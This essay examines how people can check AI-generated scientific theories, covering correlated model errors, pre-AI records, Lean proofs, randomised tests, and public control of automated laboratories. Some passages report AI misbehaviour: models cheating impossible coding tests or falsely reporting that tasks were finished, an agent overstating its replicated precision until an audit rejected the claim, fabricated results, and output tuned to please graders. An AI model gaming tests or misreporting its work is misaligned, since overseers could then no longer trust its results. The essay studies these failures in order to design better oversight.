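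Agreement between ten fields may add little evidence if the same AI did the theory and analysis in all of them, just as extra AI-run tests added little in the earlier calculation. This can happen even if the AI does not intend to deceive.

Conflict between fields is still evidence of error. An AI that carries the same assumptions into two fields will tend to hide disagreements between them, so people should take any that remain seriously. But fewer disagreements will appear, and their absence will be less reassuring than it used to be. People can also remove a conflict by adjusting one field's results to fit the other's. Some nineteenth-century geologists shortened their estimates of the Earth's age to fit Kelvin's, which made geology agree better with physics but made it less accurate.

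### Measurements older than AI

One apparent solution is to use measurements made before AI existed. On 15 April 136 BC, astronomers in Babylon recorded a total eclipse of the Sun on clay tablets. If the Earth had always turned at its present rate, the Moon's shadow would have passed about 49 degrees of longitude further west, and Babylon would have seen only a partial eclipse. The Earth must have turned faster in the past, enough that a steady clock running since then would now differ from the Earth's rotation by more than three hours.

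No AI influenced that observation, and the astronomers who made it had no theory of the Earth's rotation to defend. But modern astronomers have published the tablets and the calculation, so a language model has probably learned about both. Such a record can still refute a theory that conflicts with it, but it only weakly supports a theory that fits, because the model already had the record when it produced the theory.

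The best archives for this purpose are therefore ones that nobody has fully examined. Observatories, museums and hospitals keep photographic plates, rock cores and frozen blood samples that contain far more information than anyone has published. Even an AI that had read every paper about a collection would have no data on a chemical that nobody had measured in it. Astronomers got a new result of this kind by remeasuring the 1919 eclipse plates 60 years later.

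Another option is to train a model without the relevant records, but this is difficult because other records can reveal the same information. A developer who removed every statement of the speed of light would also have to remove tables of radio frequencies and wavelengths. A station that broadcasts at one million cycles per second has a wavelength of 300 metres, and multiplying the two numbers gives the speed. Cornelio and colleagues raise a related worry that many current tests of AI discovery use laws from textbooks, so a language model may succeed by remembering the answer.

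Old measurements are also limited in number and precision, and may not include the effect that would distinguish a new theory from its rivals. People would need to keep the originals, because if everyone uses digital copies that an AI system has cleaned up, the check depends on AI again.

### Testing a law against what is already known

AI systems can also test a proposed law by using logic to check it against theory that other scientists have established. Cornelio and colleagues describe two such systems, which several of them helped to build. AI-Descartes finds formulae that fit the data, then uses a theorem prover to work out how far each one is from a formula that follows from the background theory. AI-Hilbert uses the background theory during the search, but handles only polynomials and some related expressions.

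When AI-Hilbert finds a law that follows from its axioms, it also returns a certificate that people can check by multiplication. Here is a simple example of the idea. For an object that speeds up steadily from rest, the background theory might contain two axioms:

d − vt = 0 (distance is average speed times time)

v − ½at = 0 (average speed is half the final speed)

Adding the first expression to t times the second gives

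(d − vt) + t(v − ½at) = d − ½at².

Both expressions on the left are zero, so d = ½at². The average speed v cancels, so nobody has to measure it. Anyone can check the algebra, whether a person or an AI found the multiplier t. But the certificate is still valid if air resistance slows the object and makes the second axiom false.

A law that fits new data and also follows from axioms established elsewhere has passed a version of Whewell's test. But the test favours old theories over new ones. Einstein's formula for the energy of Bertozzi's electrons would look like a mistake if Newton's axioms were the background. AI-Descartes can choose the set of axioms that agrees better with the data, but only from the sets it is given. Cornelio and colleagues add that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms, since even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other.

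### An error that Lean exposed

Proof checkers such as Lean are useful at the prediction link. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) translated part of a widely cited 2006 physics paper into Lean and found that its main theorem about stability was false. The 2006 paper concerns a popular extension of the Standard Model with a second set of Higgs fields. The model makes sense only if its potential energy has a lowest value, or at least a lower bound.

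The energy can be written as

V = K J₂ + K² J₄,

where K is the overall size of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on the fields' relative arrangement, which works like a direction. The 2006 paper required that, in every direction, either J₄ is positive or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This does give the energy a floor in each direction. Where J₂ is negative, the floor is −J₂²/(4J₄).

But the floor can differ between directions, with no limit on how low it gets. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₄ is zero in just one direction. At a small angle of t radians from that direction, the floor can be as low as about −1/t², which is −100 at t = 0.1 and −10,000 at t = 0.01. So no single floor works for every direction, even though the potential meets the 2006 condition.

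Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work because it concerns only borderline cases. It is more worrying that the error turned up so easily, in one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalise. Tooby-Smith chose the paper partly because an error seemed unlikely. He knows of no earlier case in which formalisation exposed a serious error in a physics paper. He also made little use of AI, so people wrote and checked the Lean statements.

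Physicists learn from the corrected theorem which versions of the model are consistent, but not whether a second set of Higgs fields exists.

### Ninety-seven lines to read

Proof checkers could also reduce how much AI reasoning people have to read. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of a system in which an AI agent proposes assumptions and derives an answer in Lean. Lean checks the proof, and a person reads the assumptions and the conclusion, then accepts them or sends them back.

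Two agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked separately on four tasks.

| Task | Claude: lines a person read, out of the full proof | GPT: lines a person read, out of the full proof |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour of the next ball from a box | 23 of 363 | 24 of 289 |
| Estimate the fish in a lake | 97 of 428 | 39 of 207 |
| Decide when to salt water so that it boils soonest | 41 of 329 | 27 of 273 |
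| Predict how long coffee takes to cool | 25 of 115 | 16 of 273 |

The person read 292 of the 2,277 lines, or 13%, and left the rest to Lean. Some proofs went through several rounds of human review, up to six for Claude's fish estimate.

These tasks are much simpler than testing a new theory. The coffee problem is an exercise in introductory physics, and the observations of fish came from a simulation. Even so, the results show how much depends on the assumptions. Both agents gave the same probability, 313/384, that the next ball would be black. On the coffee, both assumed a room at 20 °C and derived essentially the same formula for the time to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C:

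time = (C/G) × ln(70/40),

where C is the heat needed to warm the cup by one degree and G is the rate at which it loses heat for each degree above room temperature. Claude ignored the heat stored in the mug and estimated about 22 minutes. GPT included it, chose a different cup and got 30 to 32 minutes for its standard case. Medvedev and colleagues count both answers as correct, which is fair because the question left the cup unspecified. For a real cup, someone would need a thermometer.

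The fish estimate is a clearer warning, because uncertainty about detection changed the answer sixfold even though Lean had checked the calculation. Lean confirmed that the average estimate was between 5,870 and 5,880 fish under Claude's main assumptions. The average fell to about 2,830 if the fish were easier to detect than assumed, and rose to about 17,000 if they were harder to detect.

Medvedev and colleagues accept that a wrong model or wrong data can still produce a wrong answer, and say that people must approve the assumptions. They also note that most scientific theories can't be proved from observations. Lean can show that a theory implies a result, but inferring the theory from the result requires further assumptions, such as a probability model.

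One proposal for saving people work is to build databases of assumptions that experts have certified. This would help with routine values, but if every field used the same database, one wrong entry could make all of them agree on a false conclusion. Each entry would therefore need to show which experiments it came from and whether an AI system had helped to produce it.

### How much each link relies on AI

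| Link | Maxwell's comparison | An AI's theory and measurements from before AI | One AI works in both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | AI absent | AI replaceable if people can derive it, otherwise AI essential | The same; Lean can check the derivation |
| Choice of test | AI absent | AI absent if people choose the records | AI replaceable if people can find facts that the fields did not borrow from each other |
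| Apparatus | AI absent | AI absent | AI absent or replaceable, depending on the instruments |
| Data selection | AI absent | AI absent if people use the original records | AI replaceable if the raw data survive, otherwise AI essential |
| Analysis | AI absent | AI absent if people do it with ordinary software | AI replaceable if people can repeat it without the AI's results |

The ratings don't show which results the AI system had seen before it proposed its theory, so researchers using this method also need to find that out.

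## Can a different AI choose the tests or do the checking?

A false theory that fits everything known will pass most of the tests anyone can run, so a poor choice of tests can hide its errors as effectively as a faulty instrument can. If the AI system that produced a theory shouldn't choose the tests, researchers could pick them at random or let a rival or another AI system choose.

### Drawing tests at random

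Suppose a false theory fails in 1% of all feasible tests. If researchers draw n tests at random, the probability that at least one exposes the theory is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for a hundred tests and 95% for three hundred. A system with the theory's own blind spot may run any number of tests without catching it, because it may never choose from that 1%. For example, someone who assumed that speed makes no difference could test Newton's mechanics on cannonballs of every size and material and never try a fast electron.

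Even a long run of random tests can miss a rare fault. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programs that students wrote for an imaginary missile-defence system. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. One program then failed 9,656 of a million further tests, or about 1%. A program with that failure rate has a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

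Software tests take very little time, but laboratory tests are slow. Each batch of the liver organoids in the Co-Scientist study takes three weeks to grow, so a laboratory growing 300 batches one after another would need about 17 years.

Researchers need far fewer tests if they can guess roughly where a theory will fail. Suppose it fails only when temperature and pressure are both in the top tenth of the range that a laboratory can reach. Evenly spread random tests land there 1% of the time. If researchers instead draw each setting from its top tenth half the time, and from the rest of its range otherwise, 25% of tests land there, and ten tests have a 94% chance of exposing the failure. But if the theory fails in an equally small region of ordinary temperatures and pressures, only 0.3% of these tests will find it, so some tests should still be evenly spread.

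If the AI system writes the list of feasible tests, the list may not include the tests that matter. People can reduce this risk by listing everything their equipment can vary, whether or not it seems relevant to the theory.

Choosing tests at random also guards against deception, since a system can't prepare for a test it can't predict. Researchers should draw the tests after the system has committed to its predictions, using something it can't influence, such as dice.

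### Asking a rival

In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition at the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, thought that light consisted of particles. He worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. Poisson's failed attempt to refute the theory had produced a much more demanding test than any Fresnel had thought of.

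People with a competing theory have a motive to look for the 1%, and they know where the two theories disagree. Another AI system may be less useful as a rival, because AI systems tend to have similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies about a hundred papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They estimated that, for the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. For the biology papers, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. This is only indirect evidence about how AI systems would choose tests, because the models were asked for hypotheses.

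The public register that Bisht and colleagues propose could let rival human scientists see each AI-generated hypothesis in time to suggest their own tests. Medical researchers already have to register clinical trials in advance, but Bisht and colleagues admit that it would be hard to get everyone to agree to a central register and comply with it.

They also want to train future AI scientists on the entries, including the failures that journals rarely publish. This could teach the systems when to abandon an idea. It could also teach them which tests outsiders tend to choose, so outsiders should enter their tests only after running them.

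### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the answer that most of the programs give. As with checks on a theory, this works best if the programs fail independently, because then two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote the programs, under instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

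| Result of a million random tests | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if programs failed independently | 126 | 115 |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as independent programs would have, and the agents' programs nearly four times as often.

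Many of the agents made the same mistake in geometry. Their programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three. The difference is large when the points are almost in a line. If two points are 2 units apart and the third is 0.1 units to the side of their midpoint, the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

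The students had shared misconceptions too. Three points lie in a line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest this may be because compilers and ordinary testing catch individual slips but leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, agreement between carefully tested programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining errors are the ones the programs are most likely to share.

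Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three of the agents' programs and counted a failure when at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the errors that only one program in a group made, but many groups still failed exactly 419 times, apparently because at least two of their programs made the mistake about circles.

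In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that improvement. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

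### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Outside programming, the most extensive measurements come from multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on a public leaderboard of 71 both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

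Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so simple agreement exaggerates how similar they are. A fairer measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

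If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer as right.

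Many of the models in these two studies are now old, but the work published in 2026 is no more reassuring. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures errors in rough numerical estimates. When n estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For the small models in the study, ρ was 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Adding more models could never raise this above 1/0.59, or about 1.7.

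Larger models' errors can be even more closely correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

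A majority vote can do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But on 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, so anyone who looked into the disagreements would nearly always have had the correct answer among the models' answers.

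A copy of the same model is likely to be a less useful critic than a different model. Bisht and colleagues point out that such a critic mostly chooses among ideas the model has already produced. They cite an evaluation in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the software that organised the agents for only 1.5%.

Researchers can make checks less alike by changing the form of the work. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a test in which models translated the same requirements into formal logic twice. Using deliberately different formal languages for the two translations reduced the rate at which both had the same wrong meaning from 25% to 22% on one set of tasks and from 10% to 6% on another.

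### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, of Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that human review of whatever the AI checkers pass may not be enough, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They study AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe.

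The argument starts with work that people are bad at judging. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the real system. Experts disagree about such questions, and there are no known answers to check their judgments against.

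The next premise is that training makes the remaining errors harder to see. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 errors and reviewers notice 90. If training removes 80 of the errors they notice, 20 remain, and reviewers notice only half of them. The agent makes far fewer errors, but a clean review is now weaker evidence that its work is correct. The number of hidden errors hasn't grown in this example, so the premise is most worrying if training also teaches agents to hide errors. That could happen, because a reviewer who rewards work that looks correct rewards work with a hidden error as much as work with none.

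Bowkis and colleagues give evidence that models present failure as success. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of cases. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent writing a test of whether a model is plotting against people might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model.

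Their last step concerns how people add up the evidence. Suppose ten papers by the same agent each double the odds that the next system is safe. If the odds start out even and the papers are independent, they rise to 2¹⁰ to 1 in favour of safety, and the probability of danger falls to 0.1%. But all ten papers may rely on one theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability of danger is about 5%, or 50 times as high, even though nobody has made a mistake in any single paper. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

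These premises apply to AI research in any field where results are hard to judge. The conclusion is more specific to alignment, because a failed test there may come too late. Physicists eventually gave up the ether after experiments went against it, and believing in it had done little harm in the meantime. If people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it. Most scientific theories are closer to the ether case, although a mistaken theory about a drug or a virus could also do harm before anyone corrects it.

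### Can models judge research?

Besides finding mistakes in calculations, checking a theory requires deciding which tests are worth running and whether a study supports its conclusion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores clearly differed.

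The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with them in 77%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60%, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

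The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposals would have worked. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had little thinking time and no web search. More effort might improve both scores.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the directions that AI agents propose with those that researchers took in later papers. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from judged the agents' proposals that matched no later paper less feasible, and less likely to succeed, than the human papers that no agent had anticipated. The mismatch alone wouldn't count against the agents, since they may have found something that people missed.

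Some models are also too lenient by default. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama 3.3 recognised only 5% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound. A prompt telling it to be aggressive raised this to 56%, but also lowered the share of sound proposals it accepted from 100% to 74%. The model could therefore tell sound proposals from unsound ones to some extent, but did so only when told to be aggressive.

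A checker that relies on another system's report can also be misled if the report is wrong about the work. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, reports that even leading models still fabricate results, that a fluent paper can hide unsupported claims, and that code can run but carry out the wrong algorithm. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives one experienced user's impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If that is right, the argument about human approval applies to AI reviewers too. A second AI should therefore start from the raw data and the original question, and see the first system's report only after reaching its own answer.

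### Checking the alarms

The first reason to use a second AI anyway is the amount of work to check. Kong and colleagues describe one system that writes complete research papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They conclude that AI produces results faster than it can verify them, and that people verify them even more slowly. An AI checker can at least read everything, including the code and appendices that human reviewers often skip.

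*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that even small models can detect the great majority of errors in proofs when given a varied set of prompts. Prompts designed to find errors also raised false alarms on up to 37% of correct proofs, but a person can check the flagged step and decide whether it is wrong.

A checker's objections are more useful than its approval. If the checker shares a blind spot with the AI that produced a false theory, both will pass the theory and people will learn nothing from their agreement. But if the checker finds an error that a person can confirm, that error counts against the theory however similar the two systems are.

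Suppose 10 of 100 analyses contain a serious error. An AI checker flags 8 of these 10, and also flags 30 of the 90 sound ones. People can then find most of the errors by reading 38 analyses instead of 100. The other two errors are among the 62 analyses that the checker passed, and they may be of a kind that both the checker and the AI that produced the analyses make.

People can look for errors the checker missed by re-examining a random sample of the analyses it passed. If they re-examine ten of the 62, they have a 30% chance of finding at least one of the two errors. Over ten such batches the chance is 97%, and they begin to learn how often the checker misses an error and what kind it tends to miss, which they can't learn by reading only what it flags.

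## What would keep experiments and measurement under human control?

To re-examine even ten of an AI system's analyses, people need the original data, a laboratory and the skill to use both. Governments and companies are spending billions of dollars on AI for science, including automated laboratories to test the ideas it generates, but this spending doesn't necessarily help people check AI. Plans for new laboratories often merge two aims, capacity and control. Capacity is the number of claims that scientists can test. Control means that people can choose a test, run it and keep the data without relying on AI developers or their systems.

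An automated laboratory owned by an AI company adds capacity for experiments but may weaken human control over them. Google DeepMind has a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. In December 2025 it also announced an automated laboratory in Britain for making and testing new materials, built to work with its AI model Gemini. If Gemini proposes a material there, directs the robots that make it and interprets the measurements, the company can test far more ideas, but the same system is involved in every step. Public laboratories may also find it harder to keep staff and funding if a company offers the same tests faster.

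### What governments are paying for

The largest programme is the US Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. The White House announced it in November 2025 to double scientific productivity within a decade using AI, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The first year's awards cover 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the latest round, in October, totalled $159 million.

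Eleven companies have promised the Genesis Mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Large teams needed a private partner to apply for one $293 million funding round, and companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 awards.

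These arrangements suit a programme meant to speed up discovery, but they would be a poor basis for checking AI. A laboratory that gets its AI tools free from a developer has a reason not to embarrass that developer, and projects that use the same models may share those models' errors.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, is building a network of automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely. NSF first planned to spend up to $100 million, but in July 2026 it awarded $380 million to 20 teams. The nonprofit Astera Institute is adding about $20 million. Separately, national laboratories will lead four projects on robots for autonomous science, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026).

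Boston University (2026) describes how its part of the NSF network should work. A researcher might ask what adding a particular gene to a bacterium would do. The system would design a test that meets safety guidelines, and the researcher would click a button to run it. Many more people would have access to experiments, but the system would choose the tests. Douglas Densmore, who founded the laboratory, also wants the network's members to use the same methods, so that a study can move from one to another. This would make results easier to repeat, but one faulty procedure could give the same wrong answer in all 20 laboratories, much as the mislabelled cancer cells did.

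The network could still strengthen human control of experiments at little extra cost. NSF could require each laboratory to accept complete instructions written by people and to return every reading. It could also keep at least two different methods in use for important measurements. Anyone relying on the network would need to know which companies supply each laboratory, since Penn State alone has 21 industrial and institutional partners.

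Ordinary laboratories may lose funding to AI projects. The US government has pledged $5 billion for AI in science, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that the Department of Energy is diverting research money to the mission. If those reports are right, the country could gain research capacity while losing some human control over experiments and measurement.

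British plans are less advanced. Google DeepMind reports that by July 2026 the government had asked for ideas for automated laboratories, and that the country already had the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory in Liverpool.

### Proposals that would help people check

Most of the measures that would strengthen control have other purposes.

| Measure | Links it would protect | Known cost | Original purpose |
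|---|---|---|---|
| Bench time at public facilities | Apparatus | About $20 million over four years for each new NSF laboratory | Testing more of AI's ideas |
| Training periods without AI agents | Choice of test, analysis | Students' time | Education |
| People directing agents | Choice of test, analysis | Experts' time | Reliable research with AI |
| Funded replication | Apparatus, data selection, analysis | Eight years for 50 experiments in one large project | Finding unreliable results |
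| Raw data with a record of its origin | Data selection, analysis | $83 million for NSF's new data systems | Reproducibility, and supplying data to AI |
| Standards held by national institutes | Apparatus | Part of existing public budgets | Trade, industry and science |

Google DeepMind suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space or instrument time to scientists who want to test computational predictions. This would increase human control only if the people who book the time can bring their own test and analyze the results themselves. A facility could reserve some hours for scientists to test AI-generated claims in which they have no stake.

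Google DeepMind also suggests that science students may need periods of work without agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, warn that some laboratory heads are considering replacing trainees with AI. If funders pay for agents instead of trainees, they argue, nobody will be left who can tell when an AI system fails. Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, propose "speed bumps", which would give scientists time to discuss which uses of AI make sense. They cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, but only 27% thought they had adequate training in them.

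*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* describes in unusual detail how people direct agents in a laboratory. Niko Reed and colleagues at the University of Maryland set the goal, the limits and the measure of success, and the agents may not change how they are scored. For the magnetic resonance spectrometer, they gave the agent an eight-step procedure and safety limits, then left it alone for almost 21 hours. It ran 151 experiments and reached its first scored measurement in 3.2 hours, which takes an expert about ten hours of concentrated work.

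The agent then claimed to have repeated its record precision. An audit recalculated all 34 scored runs from the raw data and rejected the claim. The best run had an uncertainty of 0.97 hertz, but it was one of ten at the same settings, and the median for those ten was 1.47 hertz. The group now reports both figures.

In another of the group's projects, AI systems searched for pulse sequences to control quantum spins. In simulation, the top-scoring sequence had an error 753 times smaller than that of a published sequence. The group then simulated a kind of random disorder that the score had left out, and the top-scoring sequence did worse than the published one even when the disorder was modest. A lower-scoring sequence did better than the published one under every condition tried. The test kept out of the score exposed a weakness that 49 rounds of optimisation had not removed.

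All this takes experts' time. In the group's six projects, checking the agents' results generally replaced the technical work as the slowest step. But Reed and colleagues found that AI can't yet automate the construction of new experiments, so people still control much of the apparatus.

Replication is expensive, partly because papers leave out details needed to repeat the experiments. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published its main results in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. In eight years it completed 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 was described fully enough in its paper to repeat without asking the original scientists for details. Where the team could compare effect sizes, the new effects were typically 85% smaller than the originals. Google DeepMind now pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that the scientists develop with its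 Co-Scientist system. These tests are useful, but they are first tests rather than replications, and the company that funds them also developed the system being tested.

Raw data make many checks much easier. In 2002 physicists noticed that Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs had published graphs with identical random noise for supposedly different experiments. Investigators found that he had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases they examined. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and said he had deleted most of his data files because his computer lacked space. A record of origin would show which instrument produced each file and when, and what any person or program changed afterwards. The Maryland group keeps such records for its figures and claims, including the code version.

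If the laboratory's AI could alter the files, people would need a copy outside its reach. A cheaper option is for the instrument to send an outside body a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the data since the instrument sent the hash, but not that the original data were accurate. NSF's $83 million for data systems could pay for this kind of storage, although NSF aims to make data easier for scientists and AI to use.

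National measurement institutes can help people check the instrument. The US institute, NIST, sells a powder of lanthanum hexaboride whose atomic spacing it has measured very precisely, and chemists use it to check the angles measured by an X-ray machine. Nobody appears to have proposed these standards as a form of AI oversight, but they are well suited to it because national institutes compare their measurements with one another, and people can use a reference sample without knowing anything about the AI's theory.

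US medical laboratories already have to analyse samples whose contents they don't know, usually five at a time, three times a year. An institute could go further and send automated laboratories test samples disguised as ordinary orders. Like the secret signals at LIGO, these would be harder for an AI system to recognise as tests than official samples.

### Should people lead if machines are faster?

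Some writers want people to do more than check AI's work. Shah, in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*, argues that science also forms scientists' judgement, so treating their years of training as waste misses part of the point. Thais and colleagues say that science aims at human understanding, which a machine wouldn't provide just by always predicting correctly. In the Miami Herald's *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Mohammad Hosseini, of Northwestern University, argues that developers should build AI that verifies people's work, rather than have people verify the work of autonomous AI.

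These are mainly arguments about what science is for. Someone who rejected them all and was willing to let machines make every discovery would still need a way to check whether the machines were right. Thais and colleagues set aside superintelligent AI, the case in which an independent check would matter most, because they see no evidence that it is imminent.

People can be a useful check on AI even if they are no more reliable, as long as they make different mistakes. This is why the crude outside test in the earlier calculation did more good than any number of AI-run tests. The advantage shrinks if the people rely on an AI system to explain the theory, suggest the test and summarise the result. People also make mistakes and cheat, as Schön did, and AI might have noticed the repeated noise in his data sooner. Hosseini's proposal makes good sense for this kind of error.

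Manual work is also too slow to replace robots on large jobs. Boston University's robots ran 6,000 COVID tests a day during the pandemic. People can check only a small share of work on that scale.

Some measurements can't be done by hand. For example, no person could choose which of 40 million particle collisions a second to record. People can sometimes check the automated system that does the measuring by feeding it known signals, or test another consequence of the theory with simpler equipment. Where neither is possible, they have to accept the result as unchecked or leave the question open.

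It makes sense to require a human check before a step that is hard to undo, and to let other work continue in the meantime. The most serious objection is that people could die because of the delay. Liver scarring leads to 1.4 million deaths from cirrhosis a year, according to Google DeepMind. A drug that prevented only 1% of them would save 14,000 people a year, so holding it back for a year to repeat the laboratory work would do far more harm than good. But a drug needs years of clinical trials anyway, and people could repeat the laboratory work during the first trial. A false claim also does harm, because patients may join a trial of a useless drug instead of a better one.

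### Would people still know how?

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the main difficulty. Engineers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who only watch lose the skills they need to take over, and a failure is usually harder to handle than normal running. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display that hardly changes.

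Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant have usually run it by hand, while their successors haven't. The Maryland spectrometer is a small example of why this matters. The agent chose a delay of 0.8 microseconds for one of its readings, and the physicists could see that this was sensible because they had earlier found by hand that 0.6 to 0.9 microseconds worked best. A student who had only used the agent would have had no such range to compare it with.

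da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, apply Bainbridge's argument to automated laboratories. They expect young scientists to miss out on knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how a pipette feels when something is wrong, and experienced ones to lose it gradually. This is plausible, but they argue for it rather than measure it. Shah likewise asserts that pilots, radiologists and medical students lose skills to automation.

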